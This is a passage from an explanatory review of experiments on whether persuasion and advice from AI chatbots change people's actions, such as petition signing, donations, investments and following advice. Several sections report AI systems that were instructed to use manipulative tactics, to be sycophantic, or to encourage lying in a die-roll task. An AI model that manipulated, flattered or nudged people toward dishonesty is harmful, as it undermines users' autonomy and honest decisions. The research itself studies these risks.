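A test that Hackenburg and colleagues report makes it possible to estimate how much. Their Wald test compares the differences between the eight effects on signing with the differences that chance alone would produce. If all the strategies worked equally well, the test statistic would average 7, which is one less than the number of strategies. It was 22.42. So about 7 ÷ 22.42, or 31%, of the variation between strategies is noise, and about 69% reflects real differences. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation by the square root of the real share:

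expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √0.69 ≈ true correlation × 0.83

A true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.5 on average, or slightly less if the attitude ratings are noisy too. A strong correlation would therefore look weaker because of noise in the estimates, but it would still be detectable.

The greater problem is that with only eight strategies, one or two unusual ones can change the result completely. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.60 to 0.79 around the correlation of 0.18, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relation, no relation, or a fairly strong negative one.

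The first experiment had more conditions, and its interval is narrower, at about −0.47 to 0.55. But each condition had only about 430 people, so its estimates were noisier, and the conditions may hardly have differed in how many signatures they produced. If their true effects typically differed from the average by 1 point, while chance moved each estimate by 2, even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.45. If the true effects did not differ at all, felt learning could not correlate with them.

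An opposite bias should push the correlation up. The same people supply both the attitude ratings and the signatures, so a condition that happens to contain keen participants will score well on both. This makes a correlation near zero slightly more surprising.

The difference between facts about the issue and the other strategies is better supported than the correlations. The Wald statistic and the reported effects imply that each strategy's effect has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. The other seven strategies had an average effect of about 20.2 points, 4 more than facts about the issue, and that gap is nearly three times its standard error. The researchers had also announced this comparison in advance for the second experiment. By the same estimate, the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over if–then plans could easily be due to chance.

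The effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. This shows, without relying on a correlation, that an AI can win many signatures with little or no measurable change in how people rate the petition.

### A larger body of evidence on messages

Researchers who design persuasive messages have long used ratings to choose between drafts, because measuring behaviour is slow and expensive. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined whether this works, using the 317 studies that Conner and Norman mention. The studies cover 22 message variations, each a choice between two ways of making the same appeal, such as stressing what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. O'Keefe compared effect sizes within each study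 and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

Although that seems to contradict the petition experiments, and 317 studies should count for more than 23 conditions, the two findings are not exact opposites. If stressing gains beats stressing losses by the same small margin on attitudes and behaviour, the effect sizes match, even if the ratings are little help in picking the best of several drafts. The petition experiments are about ranking, and one of their instructions, to supply facts about the issue, changed attitudes far more than the alternatives did.

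AI may also have widened the range of how much information a message can contain. A leaflet has room for only so many facts, while a chatbot can produce dozens in a few minutes. Perhaps ratings are a reasonable guide when the drafts are similar but a poor one when some contain far more information than others. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Until someone does, O'Keefe's result is a good reason not to dismiss ratings altogether, though the petition result justifies distrusting them when the highest-rated version also contains the most facts.

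### Changing opponents' minds and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changes in attitude do not match changes in signing because they occur in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did (an initial rating above 5 out of 7), an effect called mobilisation.

A hypothetical example shows how this could remove the correlation. Suppose half the participants are supporters, and one version of the AI gives facts while the other helps people plan. Among non-supporters, the facts raise attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations and the planning help raises them by 0.1. Neither changes supporters' attitudes. Both versions raise signing by 30 percentage points among supporters and by 6 among non-supporters. Averaged over all participants, the facts raise attitudes four times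 as much as the planning help does (0.20 against 0.05 standard deviations), but both versions raise signing by 18 points.

The researchers checked for a ceiling effect in the supporters' ratings, which would be a simpler explanation, and concluded that it does not account for the pattern. However, the analysis by prior support was exploratory.

New signatures could still be concentrated among supporters partly because of arithmetic. Suppose that, without persuasion, 30% of supporters and 5% of non-supporters would sign, and that the AI doubles everyone's odds of signing. The share would rise from 30% to 46% among supporters and from 5% to about 10% among non-supporters. In the Campbell paradigm's terms, the AI would have shifted both groups equally, but the gain in percentage points would be more than three times as large among supporters. The concentration therefore does not prove that mobilisation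 works by a separate psychological process.

The distinction matters to a campaign whatever the process, because the campaign needs signatures and can get them most easily from supporters who have not signed. A study that measured only opinions would find that the AI had barely affected these people.

### Beliefs, promises and money

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also found mixed effects in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two nutritional supplements. In two of the three conditions, they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In one of these, the researchers told the model which side to argue for and instructed it not to deceive. In the other, they also told it to use manipulative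 tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The third group turned over a set of cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation with an AI adds to reading one-sided material. It probably understates the AI's effect compared with no persuasion.

The researchers measured changes in belief in two ways, depending on where people started on a scale from 0 to 100. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the AI's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants then decided whether to make two commitments. The in-principle commitment was to sign a petition or to consult a financial or health adviser. The monetary commitment was to donate part of a study bonus, invest a bonus in the chosen fund, or give up some of a bonus for a trial of the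 supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

The table gives the share of people with each outcome. Figures in bold differ reliably from the cards.

| | Cards | AI, given a side to argue | AI, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | **55%** | **56%** |
| Belief flipped | 31% | **46%** | **49%** |
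| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | **39%** | **40%** |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | **42%** | **49%** |
| Belief flipped | 35% | **62%** | **65%** |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | **60%** | **62%** |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | **50%** | 59% |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | **55%** |
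| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Money was not always the hardest thing to change. In public policy, the AI's effects shrank from belief to promise to payment, but in finance it changed beliefs and investments without reliably changing requests for an adviser. In health, the manipulative version reversed some beliefs but affected neither commitment, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

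The details of the tasks explain some of this. The invested bonus could double, stay the same or halve, which made investing an attractive bet, and half the people who read the cards also took it. Unlike investors, donors know they won't get their money back. Asking for an adviser is also an odd measure of whether someone followed a recommendation, because a person the AI had fully convinced might see less need for a second opinion.

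Changes in belief could account for nearly all of the effect on petitions. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the AI's side. Someone who changed sides could therefore add to the count even if the conversation had made nobody more willing to sign petitions. About 45% of participants started out disagreeing with the AI's side, and the manipulative version raised the share of them who switched by 18 points, or about 8 in every 100 participants overall. Agreement to sign rose by 7 in 100. In the UK petition experiments, by contrast, each person got the same petition whatever they came to believe.

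Instructions to manipulate changed what the AI wrote much more than they changed people's behavior. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The shares of people who signed and who donated were almost the same with and without those instructions. Similarly, the eight petition strategies differed clearly in the techniques the AI used but only modestly in what people did.

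People's ratings of the conversations were also a poor guide to what they did. Participants found the policy conversations slightly more enjoyable and helpful than the finance ones, but only the finance ones reliably changed what people did with their money. This is weak evidence about enjoyment itself because the tasks differed in so many ways, but it does show that an average enjoyment rating of 4.1 out of 5 can come with hardly any extra donations.

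Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. On policy and health, Indian participants made more commitments of both kinds than British and American participants but strengthened their beliefs less often. These figures include the people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each sample agree to requests rather than how much an AI influences them.

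### Asking for a donation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Unlike the AI adviser in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, Claude was instructed to get people to give.

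The 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with the AI, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| | Effect on donations (points of the £1 bonus) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
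| Canvassers | +6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI minus canvassers | +14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

One point is one penny per person, so the AI raised about 21p more from each participant than the control conversation did. Its advantage over the canvassers came mostly from larger gifts. Compared with the canvassers, it increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9p.

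The result applies to typed conversation with strangers, and the stakes were low. Participants gave away money they had just received, and nobody had to find a bank card or sign up for a monthly payment.

This AI's effect on donations was more than four times the 4.9 points in the first petition experiment, where people could also give part of a bonus. The two experiments used different models, charities and bonus sizes. Another likely reason for the larger effect is that this AI asked people to donate, whereas the earlier one asked them to sign a petition and the chance to donate was an afterthought.

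The two papers appear to disagree about whether skill at changing attitudes carries over to action. In the newer paper's other experiments, AI changed people's opinions on policy more than laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers did, and opinions changed more in the conditions with more checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Information seemed to be the AI's main advantage in changing minds, but in the petition experiments, supplying facts about the issue won the fewest signatures.

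In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, one of the eight strategies from the petition experiments. Facts about what a pound pays for concern the act of donating rather than the issue of child poverty, so they should be more persuasive by the principle of compatibility. But in the petition experiment this strategy ranked somewhere between fourth and seventh out of eight. The donation experiment tested no other strategy, so it can't show that facts about impact were the reason for the AI's success.

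The petition experiments compared versions of an AI that were all fairly good at winning signatures, whereas the newer paper compared an AI with human canvassers. The AI was better at changing opinions and, in a separate experiment, at raising money. Large differences between persuaders may affect both attitudes and behaviour, even if small differences between instructions do not. However, a comparison of only two kinds of persuader can't show which of the AI's advantages mattered. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality measured, including the strength of its arguments, its empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to. The researchers note that these uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

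### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from all the experiments in the newer paper. About four and a half months after their conversation, those from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

Effects on opinions had also faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still present after one month. The newer follow-up came much later, after five to ten months, and less of the effect was left:

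| | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions: effect of AI (points) | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinions: effect of human persuaders (points) | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Donations: AI minus canvassers (points of £1) | 14.7 | 1.4 |

The AI's remaining effect on opinions was small but reliable, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument supports the findings on opinions but not those on donations, where no lasting effect appeared.

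These figures don't establish that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. The AI's lead over human persuaders on opinions fell from 5.6 points to 1.5, so about 27% of it survived. If 27% of its lead in donations had also survived, that lead would be about 4 points, which is within the confidence interval for the second donation (−2.2 to 5.0). The donation follow-up came sooner than most of the others, so one might have expected somewhat more than 27% to survive, but the interval rules out anything above about a third.

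The second donation was also a new decision, without another conversation first. Some people may have felt they had already done their share. Others might have given again if asked as persuasively as the first time, but the follow-up did not test this.

How much the fading matters depends on what the AI recommends. A signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the petition, and Save the Children keeps the money from the first appeal. Fading matters more for Tom's lentils, because changing one Tuesday's dinner does very little for his cholesterol.

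## Paid decisions after advice from an AI

When researchers told Claude to get people to donate, it raised about 21p more per person than a neutral conversation did. But usually nobody has told a chatbot which option to recommend when people ask it for help with a decision. Many people say they follow such advice, and paid decisions can test whether they do.

### A £97 prize and two kinds of advisor

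Maier and colleagues had 572 participants. About 150 served as human advisors, and the rest decided how to split the £97 lottery prize with the malaria charity. People in the two advice conditions first stated how much they planned to give, then chatted by text with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human advisor before making their final decision. The control group made only the final decision.

Participants much preferred the AI as an advisor. They judged it more rational (*d* = 0.98) and more trustworthy (0.92) than the human advisors and found its advice more convincing (0.91), but their donations showed no such difference.

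| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |
| Words the advisor wrote | 525 | 65 | |
| Advisor suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| Advisor affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |

None of the differences between the donations is statistically significant. If anything, people gave least after talking to the advisor they rated highest.

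The human advisors were strangers from the same pool of participants. They wrote about an eighth as much as the AI and shared facts and reasons far less often, so a friend or a charity worker might have received much higher ratings. More than a third of the people advised by a human didn't believe they were talking to one, although the researchers had promised that the study involved no deception. Excluding those people did not change the main results.

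The decisions involved real money, but the expected cost to each person was small. If one of the roughly 420 decision-makers won, promising £50 to charity cost each person only about 12p on average.

### How strong the evidence for "no effect" is

A difference may not be statistically significant because there is no effect or because the study is too small to detect one. To help tell these apart, Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no difference" means that the data are five times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. Someone who started with even odds should put the probability of no difference at 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%.

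| Comparison | Difference in donations | Approximate 95% interval | Bayes factor for no difference | Probability of no difference, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI minus no advice | −£4.6 | −£10.3 to £1.1 | 2.37 | 70% |
| AI minus human | −£2.5 | −£7.9 to £2.9 | 5.21 | 84% |
| Human minus no advice | −£2.1 | −£7.9 to £3.7 | 5.92 | 86% |

By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one between 3 and 10 is moderate. The paper's title says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour". This is too strong for the comparison between AI advice and no advice, because the data are compatible with the AI's advice having cut donations by £10, a third of what the control group gave.

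The factors also depend on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicts. Maier and colleagues used a standard setting that treats effects above and below 0.71 standard deviations, or about £17 here, as equally likely. "No difference" easily outperforms a rival that predicts such large effects. If the rival predicted differences of £3 or £4, the same data would produce factors closer to 1. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against large effects but little evidence for or against small ones.

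The control group also never stated a plan, so the conversation was not its only difference from the other groups. Typing "£20" before a chat might make people stick to £20. Comparing the two kinds of advisor avoids this problem, and that comparison still gave moderate evidence of no difference (4.24) after accounting for the amounts people first stated. Those amounts explained about two-thirds of the variation in final donations.

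### Why an admired advisor might change nothing

People may have admired the advice and ignored it. They may have followed it, but in different directions that cancelled out. Or the advisor may have endorsed what they already planned, which left nothing to change. An invented example shows why average donations can't distinguish between these explanations. Two people plan to give £20 and £40:

| | Advised to give | Give | Average |
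|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the advice | £50 and £50 | £20 and £40 | £30 |
| The advice has no common direction | £30 and £30 | £30 and £30 | £30 |
| The advisor affirms both plans | £20 and £40 | £20 and £40 | £30 |

To separate them, researchers need each person's plan, advice and final decision:

weight on advice = (final amount − planned amount) ÷ (advised amount − planned amount)

The weight is 0 for people who ignore the advice and 1 for people who follow it completely. It is undefined (0 ÷ 0) when the advisor affirms the plan, because following the advice and ignoring it then lead to the same donation.

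Some results suggest that people ignored the advice. The amounts the AI suggested averaged £11 more than the amounts given by the people it advised. How much people changed their first figure was also not reliably related to whether the advisor shared facts, stated a preferred split or gave reasons. But over a third of the AI conversations contained no suggested amount, and the AI may have suggested larger sums to people who already planned to give more.

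The lack of a common direction in the advice explains well why the two advice groups gave similar amounts, since the AI and the humans suggested almost the same sum on average. It explains less well why neither group gave more than the control group, because both average suggestions were above £30.4. The AI could have pushed everyone the same way, since it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it directly how to split the money. In conversation, its suggestions were much lower and varied widely, which Maier and colleagues attribute to the AI adapting to the user's perspective.

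That also fits the third explanation, and the AI never openly challenged anyone's plan. But the 87% includes implicit affirmation, such as building advice on what the person had said. An AI that accepted a plan to give £20 and then suggested £30 could count as affirming it, so a high rate of affirmation doesn't mean the advice matched the plans.

Maier and colleagues recorded planned and final donations, so they could calculate weights for the 142 conversations that included a suggested amount. These weights would be hard to interpret, because someone already tempted to give more might both lead the AI to suggest a higher amount and donate more. A better experiment would have the AI recommend a high or low amount at random, regardless of what each person had planned to give.

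### Assigning the advice at random

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension between eleven investment products, and paid them a bonus based on how their chosen portfolio performed in a simulation. After making a first choice, each participant saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, picked at random, and could revise their choice.

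The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations (interval 30% to 43%). Overall, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen, on average about halfway.

On average, the risk of people's first portfolios fell between the levels the two recommendations proposed. The aggressive advice raised the portfolios' risk and the conservative advice lowered it, so a researcher who pooled the groups would have missed much of the effect.

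People may think an AI knows more than they do about investment risk but not about how generous they should be. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covered a wider range of choices, including how much money to share with someone else. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. They said which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary AI, after chatting with a version told to be more sycophantic, or without a chat.

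The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive people further apart.

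If the same happened in the donation experiment, where one standard deviation is about £24, donations from generous and less generous people would end up about £5 closer together, and the average might not change. Maier and colleagues could check whether donations were less spread out after a conversation.

Money can also make people more willing to reject an AI's advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more. But the pension experiment also involved money, and most people there moved towards the advice. People in the donation experiment therefore probably did not simply ignore the AI. It seems more likely that its advice mostly matched their plans and otherwise moved them in different directions.

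### Does flattery explain the high ratings?

If people enjoy hearing that their plan is good, sycophancy could account for both the ratings and the donations.

The correlations in the donation experiment give this only slight support. Among people who talked to the AI, those who felt it agreed with them were barely more likely to find its advice convincing (*r* = 0.11), although they rated the quality of the advice somewhat higher (*r* = 0.25). The link with finding the advice convincing was stronger for thinking that the AI had given reliable information about the charity (*r* = 0.58). However, the AI affirmed nearly everyone, and with so little variation the correlations can't show much about the effect of affirmation.

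Experiments that vary sycophancy directly seem to conflict at first. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or did not. Participants trusted the affirming version more and rated its replies more highly. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, participants considered the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable.

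Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these results. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Ordinary chatbots may already affirm people about as much as people like. Cheng and colleagues' affirming AI endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so their experiment compared the usual amount of affirmation with less, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more.

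Flattery may therefore explain part of the AI's advantage over the human advisors, who affirmed people less often. The AI's facts and reasons probably explain more of it. But reasons can apparently make advice more impressive without making people follow it. In the pension experiment, half the participants read a short rationale for the recommendation. Choi and colleagues found no detectable effect, although their estimates (41% of the difference passed through with a rationale, 32% without) do not rule out a useful one. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, though they studied judgements about a dilemma rather than paid decisions.

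Affirmation from an AI sometimes changes how people see their own behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the affirming AI felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and said they were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Nobody checked whether they later apologised. Naveed and Fain, however, found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to an advisor were not reliably more confident in their decision than people who had not. Someone who worries that they treated a friend badly may have more use for reassurance than someone who has just chosen a donation between £0 and £97.

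### Advice that pushes one way

Advice that points everyone in the same direction can change how people behave on average when money is at stake, even if a much weaker AI wrote it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. One in ten were paid, at 50p for each point they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5. Some participants first read a short text, written by a person or by the early language model GPT-J, that encouraged either honesty or lying.

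| Average report | Advice from AI | Advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraged lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so they were already exaggerating a little. AI advice to lie raised this average by 0.6 points, or about 30p. AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect, although the average could have fallen. The figures in the table come from people who did not know who had written their text. Telling readers that an AI had written it made no difference.

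People may follow advice more readily when it permits something they are already tempted to do. Participants who had read a case for lying also rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read a case for honesty (41 versus 28 out of 100). In the donation experiment, following advice to give £37 would cost most people money, which may be one reason the AI's fairly generous suggestions did not raise donations.

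### Who advises and who is watching

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that advice from either people or AI made players more cooperative or generous in three economic games, but human advice had a larger effect. Advice increased giving by 8% in the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say, and raised contributions to a shared fund by 19%. Players also preferred human advice and would pay more for it, the reverse of the preference Maier and colleagues found.

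The effect of whether advice came from a human or an AI is hard to separate from other differences. According to the instructions in an earlier version of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), players in two of the three treatments chose their advisor, sometimes for a fee, so those who picked human advice may already have been more generous. The AI's advice for the dictator game also set out the cases for fairness, self-interest and altruism and left the decision to the player, whereas human advice appealed more to social norms. An AI that recommended an even split might have been as effective as the human advisors. The stakes were also small, about a dollar per game.

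People may also care how following an AI looks to others. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), observers held selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a human's. The observers punished both groups equally, so here too a difference in judgement did not lead to a difference in behaviour.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people reject useful advice because they expect to be observed. In each of 50 rounds, 220 participants identified a blurred picture, saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The task involved no conversation with the AI and no moral choice. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and a correct answer in one randomly chosen round earned them $5. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether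 they had won. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average participant's.

The people who expected this review switched to the AI's answer in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the other group, which switched in 44%. They were also less accurate, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. They gave up some chance of a bonus to avoid looking dependent on the AI in front of a stranger they would probably never meet again. Because both groups had a call, the call alone can't explain the difference. People told about the review may have suspected that the researcher disapproved of relying on AI, but worrying about that disapproval is also a concern about image.

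In the donation experiment, wanting to impress a human advisor might instead have made people more generous. People gave £2.50 more after talking to a human than after talking to the AI, but that difference could easily be chance, and 36% of them didn't believe the advisor was human.

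## Follow-ups and field trials in ordinary life

People in the donation and pension experiments decided what to do within minutes of getting advice, but Tom has to act days later, at home, when he is hungry and no researcher is watching. Even the packaging experiment's two-month follow-up only had people repeat the same clicks on a screen. To learn what people do in their own lives, researchers can contact them again and ask, or record the behaviour where it happens.

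### Two to three weeks after discussing a problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about possible problems, such as sleeping badly or being overdue for promotion. Participants were then randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, each involving a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. In eight conditions they discussed their problem, and in the ninth, the control, they discussed a hobby or interest.

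Right after the chat, participants rated how far they intended to follow the advice. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed it.

| What people discussed | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| A personal problem (all eight versions) | 75.6% |
| A personal problem, and the model had their personal details | 77.7% |
| A personal problem, and the model did not have their details | 73.6% |
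| A hobby or interest | 59.5% |

The eight versions differed in the instructions the model received. Giving it people's personal details, such as their age and questionnaire answers, raised reported advice-following by about 4 percentage points, with an interval from just above 0 to 8. Telling it to suggest specific, repeatable actions made no reliable difference. If–then plans work well, but people make and rehearse those plans themselves, unlike a chatbot's specific suggestions. The model may also have been fairly specific without being told to be.

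Stated intention best predicted whether people later reported following the advice. Each extra point on the intention rating roughly doubled the odds of reporting this. Once intention was accounted for, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not reliably improve the prediction. This fits the theory of planned behaviour, but people who had said they would follow the advice may also have wanted to appear consistent when asked again. Luettgau and colleagues do not report how many people intended to follow the advice and then didn't, so the size of the intention–behaviour gap in their study is unknown.

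### What "I followed the advice" can mean

The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and a 20-minute chat can contain a lot of advice. Suppose the chatbot tells Tom to cook lentils three nights a week, walk to work, use olive oil instead of butter and get his cholesterol tested again in the spring. If he buys a bottle of olive oil, he can truthfully say he followed its advice. The 75.6% probably includes many people who did only the easiest thing they were told to do.

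Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some people will also have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nearly 60% of the hobby group later said they had followed the model's advice, even though nobody had told it to give any, which hints at how easily people say yes. Many of those reports may still be true, because the model often made suggestions anyway and trying a new board game is easy.

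Even if both groups exaggerated equally, the 16-point difference between them would not measure the effect of AI advice on what people do, because the two groups reported on different advice. A person with a sleep problem has more reason to follow advice about sleep than a keen gardener has to follow advice about tulips, whoever gives it.

The study had no comparison group of people with the same problems who received no advice and later reported on the same actions. It is therefore unclear how many of those who reported following the advice would have done the same things anyway. Someone who chooses to spend 20 minutes discussing their sleep may well have already been planning to do something about it, and the researchers report no measure of such plans.

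People who found the advice more surprising were a little more likely to say they had followed it, with the odds rising by about 14% for each point on the rating. This counts slightly against the idea that people were mostly carrying out old plans, because advice to do what they already planned to do should not surprise them. However, the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, and people may remember surprising advice better.

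A stronger study would ask all participants, before the chat, to list what they planned to do about their problem. It would then give only half of them advice on that problem, and later ask both groups about the same actions. Researchers could check some of the answers against step counters, appointment records or shopping receipts.

### Serious problems and high stakes

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not rely on the AI any less when more was at stake. They measured the stakes by having a language model pick out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and grade how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were "high" or "very high".

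However, the grade applied to the most important advice in the conversation, and people may have followed a different piece of advice. A chatbot might tell an unhappy accountant to leave her firm and to update her CV. If she only updates her CV, she could still count as someone who followed high-stakes advice. The result therefore gives little reason to think that over 60% of people made major decisions on a chatbot's advice. The estimate is also compatible with people following advice slightly less often as the stakes rise.

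Whether people said they had followed the advice was more clearly related to how serious their problem was. They were most likely to say so when the problem was moderately serious, though 62% of those who rated their own problem as very severe also did. Perhaps people do not bother with trivial problems and find that the worst ones need more than a chatbot's suggestions.

Advice-following also varied by topic, at 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was reliable. That difference fits the idea of perceived control, because people can decide for themselves to go to bed earlier, while a promotion depends on their employer. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so they must be based on a somewhat different set of people.

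### Following advice without feeling better

People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the chat than people who discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small benefit or harm. People whose chatbot had their personal details reported slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

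People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, even in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's troubles. This suggests that the kind of person who reports following advice also tends to report feeling better, perhaps because they are more motivated or because they like to give researchers good news.

People may have acted on the advice and benefited from it without their well-being score rising. The score combined 90 questions about mood, health, work and social life. By the principle of compatibility, such a general score is a poor test of one specific act. Someone who follows advice to ask for a pay rise and gets one may sleep and socialise much as before. Two to three weeks is also a short time to benefit from exercise or a new job search.

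A longer programme may have more effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support students' well-being. Students in the app group gained in positive feelings relative to the control group, and their loneliness fell more steeply. These outcomes are also self-reported, and they don't show which of the app's suggestions students followed.

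### A field trial that recorded what people changed

The best recorded evidence in this area comes from an unusual group, the researchers who review papers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. For its 2025 meeting, the conference introduced a tool that checked each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. If the tool found a vague criticism, an apparent misunderstanding or an unprofessional remark, it privately suggested a change, which the reviewer could ignore.

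In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback. Reviewers made any edits on the website that delivered the feedback, so the researchers could compare saved versions instead of asking reviewers what they had changed. The researchers did not count tiny edits such as corrected typos.

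| | Received AI feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 18,946 | 22,364 |
| Updated by the reviewer | 26.6% | 9.4% |

The control group provides a measure of how many people would have acted anyway, which the study of personal advice lacks. In that group, 9.4% made updates, which suggests that roughly a third of the updates after AI feedback would have happened without the feedback.

The 17-point difference is not quite a fair comparison. It leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that got no feedback from the tool, mostly because they were already well written, while the control group includes reviews of every quality. Counting all 22,467 selected reviews corrects for this. Even if reviewers updated none of those 3,521, they updated 22.4% of the selected reviews, still 13 points more than in the control group, so the AI's advice clearly changed what some reviewers did.

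Reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added 80 words on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which judged the new versions clearer and more informative. But nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback were not changed. Reviewers who had submitted well before the deadline were more likely to make changes. They had more time left, although they may also have been more conscientious.

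Revising a review is easier than changing a diet. The text is already on the screen, the advice identifies which sentence to fix, and the job takes a few minutes. The reviewers were also experts who had finished tiring, unpaid work and had not asked for help.

### Considering a revision and making one

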